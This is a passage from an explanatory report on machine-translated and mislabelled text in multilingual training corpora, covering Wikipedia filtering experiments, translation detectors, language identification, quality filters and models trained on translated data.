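Tatariya and colleagues also tested whether the text they removed had been useful for training. In each of 50 languages, they trained one small model on the whole Wikipedia edition and another on the filtered one. As a control, they trained a third on randomly chosen articles, with the sample matched in size to the filtered edition. Each model had only about 10 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. They then scored the models on sorting texts by topic, averaging over five runs:

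| Wikipedia edition | Whole edition | Filtered | Random articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cebuano | 0.39 | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| Vietnamese | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| Yoruba | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Acehnese | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Average of the 15 tested editions in the top quality tier | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.51 |

In most languages, filtering changed the score by less than 0.05. The Vietnamese model did as well with fewer than half the articles, and the Cebuano model did much better. Acehnese, spoken in Indonesia, was the main exception. Its edition had only 13,000 articles, and MinHash removed 54% of them. Even repetitive articles may be useful when a language has so little text.

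The control is weaker evidence than it looks that the filters selected good articles. Models trained on random articles scored much lower, but something besides the choice of articles probably lowered their scores. The top tier consists of the editions that lost the least to filtering, so a random sample of matching size should have contained most of the original articles there, yet the average still fell from 0.61 to 0.51.

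In another experiment, Tatariya and colleagues continued the pretraining of XLM-R, a multilingual model, on Wikipedia editions that were not in its original training data. The topic scores for whole and filtered editions were again close. This time filtering helped Acehnese, which rose from 0.45 to 0.53, perhaps because the model's earlier training on other languages meant it needed less text. On Belebele, a reading comprehension test with four answer choices per question, the average over 17 languages was 0.25 with whole editions and 0.30 with filtered ones. Random guessing would also give 0.25, so training on the whole editions brought no measurable benefit on that test.

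They also trained two larger models, each on 100 editions. Both scored 0.25 on Belebele, and the one trained on filtered text scored slightly lower on a test of whether one sentence follows from another (0.43 against 0.44).

Developers can generally remove most of these duplicates with little harm to model performance. However, none of the tests measured truthfulness, and the models were designed to classify text or fill in missing words, not to write answers. Tatariya and colleagues chose this type because existing text-writing models had very likely trained on Wikipedia, which would have spoiled the comparison.

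### Machine-translated articles

Translation software produces different text for each source article, so a machine-translated Wikipedia edition can look as varied as the edition it came from. A duplicate filter will then not flag it. Tatariya and colleagues sorted Wikipedia editions into four quality tiers by how much the filters removed, and Greenlandic was in the best tier. Wikimedia's Language Committee decided to close the Greenlandic edition, largely because so much of it was unreadable.

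According to the committee's comment in *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*, only one or two Greenlandic users had contributed in two decades. Most articles were short or unintelligible. People took text first from experimental Greenlandic translation programs and later from tools such as Google Translate, which often produced nonsense. Eurac Research's *Greenland* adds that the articles contained grammatical errors, meaningless words and "factual absurdities". Kenneth Wehr, who tried to rescue the edition, found that many pages looked like Greenlandic only to people who couldn't read it.

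The factual absurdities are the most directly relevant to truthfulness, since they suggest that bad translation had introduced false statements as well as clumsy ones. Nobody appears to have counted them. Closing the edition stops people from adding more, but it doesn't remove old articles from existing corpora. FineWeb2's snapshots, for example, end in April 2024, before the closure.

Other small Wikipedia editions have similar problems. *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* (Judah, 2025), an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that volunteers working on four African languages estimated that 40% to 60% of the articles in their editions were uncorrected machine translations. The magazine itself examined the edition in Inuktitut, a Canadian language related to Greenlandic, and estimated that more than two-thirds of the pages longer than several sentences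 contained some machine-translated text. These two estimates aren't comparable, because a page with one translated paragraph would count in the Inuktitut figure but might not in the African one. Both also come from editions where people had already noticed a problem, so they are weak evidence about small editions in general.

Records of how articles were created give a more systematic but less direct measure. *Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion* (2026) checked 889 articles in various languages for signs of bots or of Wikipedia's translation tool, which labels articles made with it. It flagged 44 of 106 Swahili articles (41.5%), compared with 15% in Hindi, 13% in Vietnamese and 7% or less in most European languages.

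The Swahili figure counts bot-written articles and translations together, and it can include translations that an editor carefully corrected. It also misses any article that someone translated elsewhere and pasted in. The Vietnamese figure is low even though MinHash removed more than half of that edition, probably because the 889 articles covered a chosen set of concepts, whereas bots tend to write about species and places.

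Duplicate filters may not catch bad translations, but the script filter occasionally did. For instance, most of the Assamese article on Alexander Fleming was copied directly from the English one. Tatariya and colleagues attribute this to translation tools, which can leave whole sections untranslated. The filter could find the English text because Assamese uses a different script. It would miss the same mistake in Yoruba or Greenlandic, which use the Latin alphabet. It would also miss bad translations written in the right language.

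### The feedback loop

The "doom spiral" in the magazine's headline is a feedback loop in which people fill a small Wikipedia with bad machine translations, developers train translation systems on it, and those systems produce more bad articles. Eurac Research makes the same point about Greenlandic, a language in which Wikipedia can become one of the main bodies of online text.

There is good evidence that Wikipedia's faults reach training data. According to Tatariya and colleagues, multilingual BERT, an influential early model, was apparently trained on the unfiltered Cebuano, Swedish, Dutch and Vietnamese editions. These faults can also affect the tools that select other text. Penedo and colleagues used Wikipedia to build lists of each language's most common words, which their pipeline uses to decide which documents to keep. Some editions contained so much English that many of the listed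 words were English, and the researchers had to correct for this.

The rest of the loop is supported mostly by argument rather than evidence. Testing it would require training a translation system with and without the machine-translated articles from a small Wikipedia, then comparing the quality of its translations. No published study appears to have done this. The experiments on filtered editions removed duplicates and did not test translation, so they can't be used to resolve the question.

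Greenlandic has so little text of any kind that a system would translate it poorly even if nobody had ever put a bad translation on Wikipedia. This scarcity is a simpler explanation than the loop for the nonsense that both early and recent software produced, although the loop fits too. The early programs can't have learned their mistakes from articles they had yet to produce. Later systems may have learned from those articles, but they also had other sources, and nobody has measured how much the articles contributed to their errors.

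## What detectors and filters catch and what they let through

Duplicate filters leave most machine-translated text in place, so developers who want to remove it must recognise it another way. They can judge the wording of a page, look for traces of translation software in its code, check whether the same text exists in other languages, or ask people to inspect websites. But the builders of the largest open corpora rely mostly on filters designed for other problems, such as text in the wrong language.

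### Detection from the text alone

Yemanberhan, Mitra and Eiselen (2026), in *Human vs Machine Translation Detection*, tested whether detectors can tell machine translations from human ones without seeing the source text. The texts were in English, Spanish, Swahili and Afrikaans, and came from EU legislation, World Health Organization medical material, a collection of conversational sentences, and FLORES+, a standard benchmark for translation systems. They paired each human translation with machine translations of the same source sentence, so a detector could not succeed by recognising the topic.

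Seven systems translated text into English and Spanish. Four were open: NLLB-200, which only translates, and small versions of the general-purpose language models Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2. Three were commercial: GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Swahili and Afrikaans tests used only the four open systems.

Yemanberhan and colleagues also used the three commercial models as detectors, asking each one to label texts as human or machine translations, first without examples and then with six labelled examples in the prompt. For comparison, they trained two smaller models, mDeBERTa and XLM-R, as classifiers. They trained the English and Spanish classifiers on legislation and the Swahili and Afrikaans ones on a much smaller set of FLORES+ sentences. All the machine translations in the training data came from the four open systems, so the commercial translations tested the classifiers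 on systems absent from their training data.

The table gives some of the results. The first figure in each cell is the share of human translations the detector labelled correctly, and the second is the share of machine translations it caught.

| Test text | GPT-5, no examples | XLM-R, single sentences | XLM-R, longer passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| English legislation | 74% / 20% | 60% / 83% | 74% / 58% |
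| English medical | 88% / 15% | 33% / 69% | 76% / 97% |
| English conversation | 80% / 14% | 36% / 72% | 64% / 96% |
| Spanish legislation | 86% / 57% | 63% / 65% | 77% / 77% |
| Spanish medical | 82% / 58% | 51% / 81% | 71% / 89% |
| Afrikaans conversation | 80% / 24% | 72% / 78% | 78% / 82% |
| Swahili conversation | 80% / 38% | 52% / 58% | 81% / 87% |

The prompted models labelled most texts as human-written. Without examples, the three models caught between 14% and 30% of the machine translations into English. They caught 56% to 60% in Spanish, but adding examples cut that to between 25% and 41%. In English, examples had no consistent effect. On the medical text, Claude's rate fell from 16% to 5%, while Gemini's doubled to 34%. All three models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

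The trained classifiers caught far more machine translation, but they also raised many false alarms on single sentences. On the English medical sentences, XLM-R labelled two-thirds of the human translations as machine-made. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the two figures in each cell, was 51%, when guessing would give 50%. Balanced accuracy rose to 86% on passages of up to 300 tokens, usually two to five sentences. Longer passages helped in most tests, but on English legislation XLM-R's balanced accuracy fell from 71% to 66%, while mDeBERTa's rose from 66% to 80%.

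Both classifiers were worse at detecting translations from unfamiliar systems. In all 20 comparisons in English and Spanish, the share they caught was 6 to 12 percentage points lower for the commercial models than for the open systems. There was no such comparison for Swahili and Afrikaans, so the scores for those languages are probably too high. None of the seven systems used statistical machine translation, which produced much of the web's older machine-translated text. A classifier might miss that text because it is unfamiliar, or catch it easily because the translation is bad.

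The prompted models detected poor machine translations much more often than good ones. Yemanberhan and colleagues sorted the translations into three groups by an automatic quality score. With examples in the prompt, the models caught 45% to 46% of the poorest group but only 15% to 17% of the best. Poor translations are more likely to change a text's meaning, and the models missed more than half of them. On passages, XLM-R caught about the same share of the poorest group (82%) as of the best (83%), whereas mDeBERTa caught 88% of the poorest and 55% of the best.

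These results are hard to apply to the web mainly because all the human text in the experiment was itself translated. In most web corpora, the human text to be kept would include a lot of native text. Native text lacks the traces that both human and machine translators leave, which could make it easier to distinguish from machine translation. But the classifiers never saw native text in training, so they might mislabel it. Some of the "human" translations may also be machine translations that a person corrected. Differences of a few points deserve little weight, because the paper describes its classifier results as averages of three training runs in one place and as the results of a single run in another.

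### How a detector changes a corpus

Filtering can increase the proportion of machine translations in a corpus if the detector removes a larger share of the human-written documents than of the machine translations. Suppose a corpus has 400 machine translations and 600 human-written documents. With examples in the prompt, GPT-5 recognised 80% of human translations and caught 16% of machine translations in two of the English tests. At those rates, it would keep 480 of the human-written documents and 336 of the machine translations. Filtering would remove 184 documents and raise the proportion of machine translations from 40% to 41%.

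In general, if the machine-translated share is $m$, the detector catches a share $c$ of the machine translations and it keeps a share $k$ of the human text, the share after filtering is

$$m' = \frac{m(1-c)}{m(1-c) + (1-m)k}$$

The share of machine translations falls only if $c$ is larger than $1-k$, that is, if the detector flags a larger proportion of machine translations than of human documents. GPT-5 flagged 16% of machine translations and 20% of human documents.

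Suppose the detector correctly classifies 84% of each kind of document, which is close to XLM-R's result on Swahili conversational passages. It would keep 504 human documents and 64 machine translations, so machine translations would make up 11% of the new corpus.

The number of human documents lost for each machine translation removed depends on how much of the text is machine-translated. If only 50 of the 1,000 documents were machine translations, the same detector would remove 42 of them along with 152 human documents. Without a reliable estimate of the machine-translated share of web text in a language such as Swahili, a developer can't tell in advance whether removing the machine translations is worth losing the human documents.

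### Language identification

None of the open pipelines described below runs a detector of this kind on every document. Their first large cut comes from language identification.

Older multilingual corpora used the same language-identification confidence threshold for every language, such as 0.7 in mC4 and 0.5 in CC100. For FineWeb2, Penedo and colleagues set each language's threshold one standard deviation below its median score, but never lower than 0.3 or higher than 0.9. The thresholds are about 0.88 for Arabic, 0.9 for Russian and 0.3 for Swahili. They tested this method by training models on text selected at different thresholds. On a combined score where zero means guessing, the Swahili models scored 8.8% with no threshold and 10.9% with a threshold of 0.3. mC4's threshold of 0.7 would have removed at least 70% of the Swahili documents.

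Identification errors affect small languages most because they are rare. Suppose 100 pages in a million are in Dagbani, and a classifier recognises 98 of them but also labels 0.1% of all other pages as Dagbani. That adds about 1,000 wrong pages, so only about 9% of the resulting corpus would be in Dagbani. *OpenLID-v3* (Fedorova, Arefyev and colleagues, 2026) cites a real case in which a classifier had a median benchmark score of 98%, but the web corpora it produced had a median of only 5% of their text in the right language.

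The first version of FineWeb2's Dagbani corpus held two terabytes of text, most of it English and German. The filter that checks for common Dagbani words missed this at first because its word list included English words from the Dagbani Wikipedia. With a clean list, the filter removed more than 99% of the corpus.

For small languages that are easily confused with larger ones, they added a check for words common in the small language and rare elsewhere. In samples labelled by native speakers, the share of text in the right language rose from 69% to 95% for Bavarian, but only from 2% to 27% for Gilaki, a language of Iran, and from 2% to 4% for Moroccan Arabic.

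The language classifier used for HPLT 3.0 had no category for Serbian in the Latin alphabet, so it usually labelled such text as Bosnian or Croatian. According to Fedorova and colleagues, half of the Bosnian corpus was Serbian. They also describe "trash bin" languages, whose labels the classifier gives to text that fits no category, such as computer code or languages it doesn't cover. In HPLT 3.0, the trash bin was Ligurian, a regional language of Italy.

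These errors could also explain why a model performs poorly in a small language. If most of a model's "Gilaki" training text is in another language, the mislabeled text, rather than machine translation, may be the reason it answers badly in Gilaki.

Language identification removes little machine-translated text, because a Swahili translation is still in Swahili. It may remove some of the worst translations by accident. Penedo and colleagues note that low classifier confidence often goes with noisy text, and a translation that leaves half its sentences in English could get a low score.

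### Why fluent translations pass quality filters

Quality filters measure surface features of a text. FineWeb2 requires each text to have at least 50 words, including at least two from a list of common words in its language, and limits repeated lines and symbols. Penedo and colleagues adjusted other limits for each language, such as those on average word length and the share of lines that don't end in punctuation, because German words, for example, are longer than English ones and Chinese words are shorter. To choose how to set these limits, they trained 207 small models.

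One of the chosen methods sets the filter's limit so that 10% of the language's Wikipedia would fail, an idea Penedo and colleagues took from CulturaX, an earlier corpus in 167 languages. This makes Wikipedia the standard for normal text. If much of a small Wikipedia edition is uncorrected machine translation, as volunteers estimated for some African languages, the filter will be set to accept similar text.

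Oepen and colleagues score each document in HPLT 3.0 on similar properties, including length, odd characters and how much of it is in the expected language. They then sort the documents into levels from 5 to 10, so developers can choose how strict to be. Neither system checks whether the sentences make sense.

Other pipelines use perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. If the model gives every token a probability of one in 20, the perplexity is 20. CC100's pipeline used this score as an indication of quality. Incoherent text usually has high perplexity, so a bad word-for-word translation may too. But translation systems are built to choose likely wording, and translated text tends to have a narrower vocabulary than native text, so a fluent machine translation can easily have lower perplexity than a blog post full of slang.

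Newer pipelines train classifiers to recognise useful pages, such as educational ones. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) compared classifiers trained on different language families by how they scored French pages. One trained on Finnish, Estonian and Hungarian ranked the pages much as a French classifier did, with a correlation of 0.89, and one trained on Romance languages, including French, matched the French classifier no more closely.

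The paper suggests that multilingual classifiers respond to features found in many languages. A classifier trained on Finnish, for instance, can hardly be judging French style. The shared features would include the headings "Introduction", "Thesis" and "Conclusion", which appear in an essay on poetry that the French classifier had underrated. Translation preserves headings and structure, so a machine-translated school essay should get a high score even if the translation has reversed the meaning of a sentence, although the paper did not test translated pages.

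Filters could check for translation errors if they had the original text. Developers who produce their own translations have that text. *Scaling, Simplification, and Adaptation*, for example, dropped any document with a translated sentence more than twice as long as its source. Filters for web text usually lack the original because translated pages are seldom labeled with their source.

Even the length check, which *Scaling, Simplification, and Adaptation* (2025) applied to Indonesian and Tamil, would miss a wrong word in a sentence of normal length.

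### Steps aimed at machine translation

A few projects look for machine translation directly. The easiest way is to search a page's code for traces of translation plug-ins, as the HPLT 2.0 pipeline did. HPLT 3.0 uses an updated version of that pipeline and may still include this step, since Oepen and colleagues mainly describe what they changed. The check works however fluent the translation is, but it misses text that someone translated elsewhere and pasted into an ordinary page.

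HPLT 3.0 labels documents by type in 104 languages, using a retrained version of the classifier that picked out machine-translated documents in HPLT 2.0. Labeled documents stay in the corpus, so each developer can decide what to do with them.

Inspecting websites by hand is slower than applying a rule, but a person who knows the language can spot machine translation that a rule would miss. Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues used manual inspection to reject machine-translated sites from their South Slavic corpora, CLASSLA-web 2.0, which hold 17 billion words in seven languages. They crawled national web domains such as Slovenia's .si, then removed menus, duplicates, texts under 75 words and everything from the sites that failed inspection.

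Rejecting whole sites suits machine-translated text because one site can publish thousands of translated pages. It is less useful for text scattered over many small sites, and it throws out any good pages on a rejected site.

Thompson and colleagues found that text that exists in many languages is more likely to be machine-translated, so a pipeline could also filter by this multi-way parallelism. Such a filter does not depend on style, so it should work on fluent translations. But it would need to compare text across languages, and FineWeb2 and HPLT 3.0 process each language separately.

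Oepen and colleagues have already done much of the work of matching web text across languages, to build training data for translation systems. They published about 1.1 billion sentence pairs, extracted from the cleaned HPLT 3.0 corpus, that link English with 28 European languages. They also matched whole documents across all these languages. A developer could use the same matches to find pages that exist in 20 languages and drop the non-English versions.

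However, parallelism doesn't distinguish good translations from bad ones, or originals from copies. A strict filter would delete the Bible, and in the many small languages whose corpora consist mainly of Bible and Wikipedia pages, it could remove most of the text that people translated with care. To avoid this, the filter would need a list of trusted sites to exempt.

The African-language project AfirkaLLM focuses its filtering on identifying languages correctly. The laboratory Data Science for Social Impact started with 892,000 candidate pages from Common Crawl and kept the 109,062 on which two language classifiers agreed. It pooled these with existing collections, then removed about nine million documents that were too short and a million exact duplicates. Its account describes no step for filtering out machine-translated text. Since the pool includes FineWeb2, HPLT and Wikipedia, it probably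 retains whatever machine-translated text they contain.

"Cleaned" corpora can also have simpler faults. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026), which describes a Somali-only corpus, found that exact duplicates made up 17.3% of the cleaned Somali text in HPLT 2.0.

Much less is public about how the leading commercial laboratories filter their data. In *Do Language Models Care About Text Quality?*, van Noord, Kuzman and colleagues (2024) observed that developers often clean web corpora further before training but usually don't explain the steps well enough for others to repeat them, citing papers by DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. One exception is DeepMind's published quality rules for its Gopher model, which cover things like word counts and repetition. FineWeb2 uses a version of them. A laboratory could be running a good translation detector without saying so, which makes open corpora an uncertain guide to what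 commercial models learn from.

### Whether cleaner corpora give better models

Filtering is worthwhile only if it improves the model. In 2024, van Noord and colleagues compared four web corpora to test whether the ones people rated higher also produced better models.

For each of 11 European languages, including Albanian, Icelandic and Maltese, two professional linguists read 200 paragraphs from each available corpus and sorted them into five categories, from "wrong language" to "publishable". In the seven languages found in all four corpora, about 84% of paragraphs from MaCoCu and OSCAR were running text with at most small mistakes, compared with 79% for CC100 and 64% for mC4. In the Maltese part of mC4, 164 of the 200 paragraphs were in another language or in no language.

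The researchers then continued pretraining XLM-R on each corpus, covering Albanian, Croatian, Icelandic, Serbian and Slovenian. They scored the models on four tasks: labelling parts of speech, finding names, choosing the more plausible cause or effect of an event, and judging whether a speaker is committed to a claim. CC100 did best, with an average rank of 1.25 (1 is best), followed by MaCoCu at 2.40 and mC4 at 2.80. OSCAR, which the linguists had rated highly, came last at 3.05.

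OSCAR was also the smallest corpus, so Van Noord and colleagues compared the models again after a fifth of the training, when corpus size should matter less. The models trained on OSCAR caught up with those trained on MaCoCu and mC4, but the CC100 models stayed ahead. The researchers concluded that human-judged text quality did not seem to play a significant role in the models' performance.

This result provides little evidence about machine translation, because the linguists had no category for it and would have counted a fluent machine-translated paragraph as publishable. XLM-R was also originally trained on CC100, which the researchers suspect helped CC100 win, though they could not explain why. None of the four tasks measured factual accuracy, and the models don't write text. The researchers acknowledged that data quality might matter more for models that do.

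In later experiments with text-generating models, filtering did help. Penedo and colleagues trained models of 1.46 billion parameters on data from before and after each step of the FineWeb2 pipeline. In the six languages with step-by-step scores, which do not include Swahili, quality filtering raised the combined test score by between 0.9 points (Thai) and 3.9 points (French). FineWeb2 also produced better models than earlier multilingual corpora in 11 of 14 languages, although in some languages a corpus designed by specialists in that language did better still.

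Removing the lowest-scoring text seems to help, but keeping only the highest-scoring text may not. Oepen and colleagues trained Spanish models on the lowest-scoring documents in HPLT 3.0, on the highest-scoring ones, and on a random selection. The lowest-scoring documents gave clearly worse results, but the highest-scoring ones were not clearly better than the random selection, perhaps because they were too alike. The results for French were similar.

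Their comparison of whole corpora is harder to explain. They trained models of 2.15 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens from each of four corpora and tested them in seven languages. MADLAD-400, which Google released in 2023, came first, although it has only about a fifth as much non-English text as HPLT 3.0, which came second, ahead of HPLT 2.0 and FineWeb. Oepen and colleagues say the result calls for further study. *SomaliWeb v1* describes MADLAD-400 as an audited corpus, so human checking may partly explain the result, but the corpora differ in too many ways to be sure.

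The tests may also hide the effect of machine-translated training data. Penedo and colleagues point out that many tests in languages other than English are machine-translated, and Van Noord and colleagues used Google Translate to make some of theirs. A model trained on translationese might score higher on such tests than a model trained on native text. A filter that removed machine translation could then look harmful even if it improved the model's answers to real users.

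Most of these scores also combine many skills. Oepen and colleagues' set of 127 tasks includes some on truthfulness, but they report one combined result from the 26 tasks that gave a stable signal. They left out Basque and Galician because none of the tests in those languages suited small models early in training. The evidence on filtering is therefore weakest in the smaller languages, where machine translation is thought to be most common.

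### The cost where text is scarce

A developer with trillions of tokens of English can discard most of them and still have enough. But in Data Science for Social Impact's pool of African text, 173 of the 256 languages have fewer than a million tokens each, and 86 have fewer than ten thousand. When a detector wrongly flags text in these languages as machine-translated, filtering removes text that is hard to replace.

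Stricter language identification can reduce false labels but miss more text. Fedorova and colleagues tried accepting a label only when two classifiers, OpenLID-v3 and GlotLID, agreed on it. On sentences from parliamentary debates, the rule raised the share of correct labels for Latin-script Serbian from 95% to 98%, but the share of Serbian sentences it found fell from 54% to 29%. On posts by Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian Twitter users, the classifiers never agreed on a correct label. The HPLT project still chose this rule for HPLT 4.0 because it gave the fewest false labels across many languages.

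A translation detector could discard more usable text. In Yemanberhan and colleagues' test on Swahili conversational passages, mDeBERTa wrongly flagged 40% of the human translations and missed 36% of the machine translations. XLM-R did much better on the same passages, but a developer would need labelled Swahili text to know which model to choose. Such text is rare in small languages. FLORES+, which supplied the training sentences for the Swahili classifiers, covers about 225 language varieties, far fewer than FineWeb2. Many of the missing languages have no translation software either, which makes the gap less important.

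A detector that has learned the traces of translation will probably also wrongly flag careful human translations more often than native text. In a language whose main written sources are a Bible, health leaflets and translated government notices, filtering out the flagged text could remove some of the most reliable text along with the errors.

Developers can reduce these losses by labelling suspect documents instead of deleting them, as HPLT does with document types. They can then train one model with the suspect text and one without it. Penedo and colleagues also published a version of FineWeb2 from before quality filtering, so others can apply different rules.

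Another option is to find more good text. Data Science for Social Impact asked 85 contributors in 19 countries to suggest websites in 34 languages, and they supplied 700 addresses as starting points for Common Crawl. The crawl that followed, in late 2025, collected 343,000 additional pages in African languages, and the number of pages in Setswana almost quadrupled. People who read these languages chose the starting points, but the crawler followed links to other sites, so the new pages still need checking for machine translation.

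## Experiments that train models on machine-translated text

Several research teams have compared language models trained on machine-translated text with models trained on other text. In most of these experiments, the models trained on translations did better. Models that learned a language largely from machine-translated text have often matched or beaten models trained on ordinary web pages at school science questions and commonsense reasoning, but they have usually done worse on grammar, idioms and local knowledge.

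The results do not apply directly to the web because the researchers chose what to translate, and most of them chose good English text, such as educational pages. A web crawler collects translations that website owners made for their own reasons, often from poor articles and with older software.

### Learning nine languages from educational pages

The longest training run on selected translations comes from *Multilingual Language Model Pretraining using Machine-translated Data* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers started with about 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of English web pages that a classifier had rated as educational. They split the pages into sentences, translated each sentence separately into nine languages with NLLB-200, and rejoined the translated sentences. They used a small, 1.3-billion-parameter version of the model to see whether training would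 work with imperfect translations.

The resulting corpus, TransWebEdu, contains 1.7 trillion tokens. About 184 billion of them are Swahili, roughly 50 times as many as the University of Pretoria laboratory found in the best open collections, although the two counts may be based on different ways of splitting Swahili words into tokens.

Wang and colleagues then trained TransWebLLM, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, on about 1.5 trillion tokens of this corpus. The English text was original, but the text in the other nine languages was all machine-translated. In the earlier version of the paper, TransWebLLM averaged 44.4% over five tests in Swahili, against 40.2% for Gemma, a Google model twice its size, and both models averaged 43.8% across the nine translated languages. The version published in November 2025 gives the Swahili scores as 43.8% and 40.2%.

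The Swahili average combines tests of several skills. TransWebLLM led by 6 points at choosing the likelier cause or effect of an event, but by less than 1 point on hard school science questions (27.7% against 27.1%), where random guessing would score about 25%. Its largest lead, 9 points, was on TruthfulQA.

TransWebLLM's science results were better in some other languages. On the hard questions in French, it scored 35.2%, while CroissantLLM, a French and English model trained on twice as many tokens, scored 25.8%. On easier questions in Welsh, TransWebLLM scored 43.4%, compared with 27.9% for Gemma and 40.4% for BritLLM, a larger model for British languages. A model can evidently answer factual questions in a language even when all its training text in that language was machine-translated. But the experiment can't show that TransWebLLM learned the facts from the translations, because its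 training text also included the English originals and it may have learned the facts from those.

### What ordinary web text added

Wang and colleagues continued the training in two stages. In the first, they mixed translations with about 45 billion tokens of ordinary web text, divided equally among the ten languages. In the second, they added multiple-choice questions that a language model had written from English web pages, followed by Python code and other questions and answers.

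| Test (% correct) | Translations only | After web text | After questions and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| French grammar and vocabulary | 65.1 | 74.8 | 76.1 |
| Indonesian cultural reasoning | 48.8 | 57.6 | 58.9 |
| Global-MMLU, average of nine languages | 25.7 | 26.5 | 32.3 |
| Hard school science, Swahili | 27.7 | 27.7 | 33.8 |
| TruthfulQA, Swahili | 34.0 | 28.4 | 22.1 |
| TruthfulQA, Welsh | 27.1 | 26.4 | 26.8 |
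| TruthfulQA, English | 22.9 | 21.7 | 25.6 |

The clearest gain was in knowledge of the language itself. TransWebLLM's French score rose by almost 10 points after it was trained on the web text, having been below the scores of all seven models it was compared with, the lowest of which was 72.3%. The French part of the web text was only about 4.5 billion tokens, compared with the roughly 150 billion tokens of translated French the model had already seen. The test appears to have only 119 questions on grammar and 119 on vocabulary, judging by the steps between possible scores, but a rise this large is probably more than chance.

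Native speakers wrote the Indonesian test, which asks for the more likely cause or effect in situations that depend on local culture. Each question has two options, so the model's score of 48.8% was no better than guessing. Web text improved the score here too, but Sailor2, a model built for South-East Asian languages, still scored higher, at 62.6%.

Global-MMLU consists of exam questions with four options each, and TransWebLLM scored at the level of guessing until the last stage of training. It also scored only 24.7% in English, where its training text was original, so translation is not the obvious cause. CroissantLLM scored 25.4% in French. Some of TransWebLLM's later rise may come from practice with multiple-choice questions, since the last stage included two billion tokens of them.

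Swahili scores on TruthfulQA, the only test in the table designed to measure truthfulness, fell by 12 points while the model's science scores rose. As the idea of imitative falsehoods would predict, ordinary web text may have taught the model popular myths that the educational pages left out. But there was no similar fall in English or Welsh.

The Swahili test may also be a poor measure of what a model knows. The highest Swahili score, 35.3%, went to AfriTeVa, a model for African languages that did no better than guessing at choosing between two story endings. Wang and colleagues used a multiple-choice form of TruthfulQA, on which guessing gives a little over 20%. A model that picks a true answer from a list may still write a false one without options to choose from.

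### Good translation or good English?

The models compared with TransWebLLM differed from it in size, design and training data. *MultiSynt/MT* (Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues, 2026) reports a more controlled comparison. The researchers translated 155 million documents, or about 100 billion tokens, from the highest-rated part of Nemotron-CC, an English web corpus, into 36 languages. The translations total about 4.8 trillion tokens. The Maltese translations contain 182 times as much text as the Maltese part of HPLT 3.0.

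They trained models of 2.15 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, using either these translations or ordinary web text from HPLT 2.0. All the models had the same design and training settings. Averaged over Danish, Dutch, Italian, Portuguese and Swedish, the models trained on translations needed 28 billion tokens to reach the web-text models' final score. By the end of training, they scored about 15% higher than the web-text models in relative terms.

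Idahl and colleagues point out that this gain could come entirely from the quality of the English source. They translated only the best-rated English pages, while HPLT 2.0 was filtered less strictly. To isolate the effect of translation, they would have to filter the native text just as strictly, which would leave very little text in a small language.

Models trained on better translations also scored about the same on the multiple-choice tests as models trained on worse ones. For Swedish, Idahl and colleagues trained three models, two on translations from different versions of Tower+, a language model specialised in translation, and one on translations from the much smaller OPUS-MT. The three models' scores were almost identical, although native speakers of seven languages had rated translations of ten documents and all seven preferred Tower+ to OPUS-MT. Wang and colleagues had a similar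 result when they translated text into French, German and Spanish with Mistral 7B, a general-purpose language model, instead of NLLB-200. The two resulting models averaged 47.2% and 46.7%.

Differences did appear when the models wrote text. Idahl and colleagues had each model continue 100 sentence openings in each of five languages, and used another language model, DeepSeek V3.1, to compare the continuations for fluency. It rated the models trained on Tower+ translations more fluent than those trained on OPUS-MT translations, and rated all of them at least as fluent as models trained on web text.

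Human readers disagreed with part of this. They compared continuations in six languages and more often chose the web-text model in five (Swedish, Finnish, Dutch, Danish and Spanish). They made only 482 judgments, about half in Swedish, so neither result settles which models write better. Judging fluency also doesn't test whether the continuations were true.

### Translated text and school science

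In *How Can Synthetic Data Improve Multilingual Language Model Pretraining?*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) started with Cosmopedia, a collection of textbook-style English passages that a language model wrote. They translated it with NLLB-200 into Indonesian, Vietnamese, Thai, Turkish, Chinese and Swahili.

For each language, they trained separate models of 1.1 billion parameters on four kinds of text: raw web text from MADLAD-400, the same corpus cleaned with handwritten rules, raw web text filtered with a new classifier, and translated Cosmopedia. They used 20 billion tokens per model, or 10 billion for Swahili. The training data included no English text that could have supplied facts, so this is a better test than TransWebLLM of whether models can learn facts from translations.

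| Test (average % correct over six languages) | Raw web | Cleaned web | Filtered web | Translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier school science | 34.8 | 35.3 | 35.3 | 36.0 |
| Hard school science | 23.8 | 24.5 | 24.6 | 26.0 |
| Choosing how a text continues | 32.0 | 32.8 | 32.1 | 32.5 |
| Cause and effect | 58.1 | 58.3 | 58.1 | 55.9 |

(For cause and effect, the paper gives the cleaned corpus an average of 59.67, but its six language scores average 58.33.)

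Training on translations gave the best science scores, but the differences were small. On the hard questions, none of the models scored far above the 25% or so expected from guessing. Chinese accounted for a large part of the gain, and Zhu and colleagues describe the Chinese web text as extremely poor. In Swahili, training on translations gave 31.0% on the easier questions, compared with 30.9% for raw web text.

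Zhu and colleagues conclude that training directly on translations adds world knowledge but harms fluency. Their evidence for the harm to fluency is the cause-and-effect test, which is a loose measure because it also requires common sense. In their own English experiments, a model trained on the original English Cosmopedia scored 62.0% on this test, compared with 67.7% for one trained on raw English web text, but did better on science. The same gain and loss therefore appeared without translation, so they may come from Cosmopedia's subject matter and style.

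Zhu and colleagues built a classifier, SynRank, to get the benefit of the translations without training the language model on them. They used 10,000 translated Cosmopedia passages as examples of good text and 10,000 raw web pages as examples of bad text, then kept the web pages that the classifier scored highest. These pages worked about as well as those chosen by handwritten rules. In Vietnamese, keeping a smaller share of the pages raised the language model's scores further.

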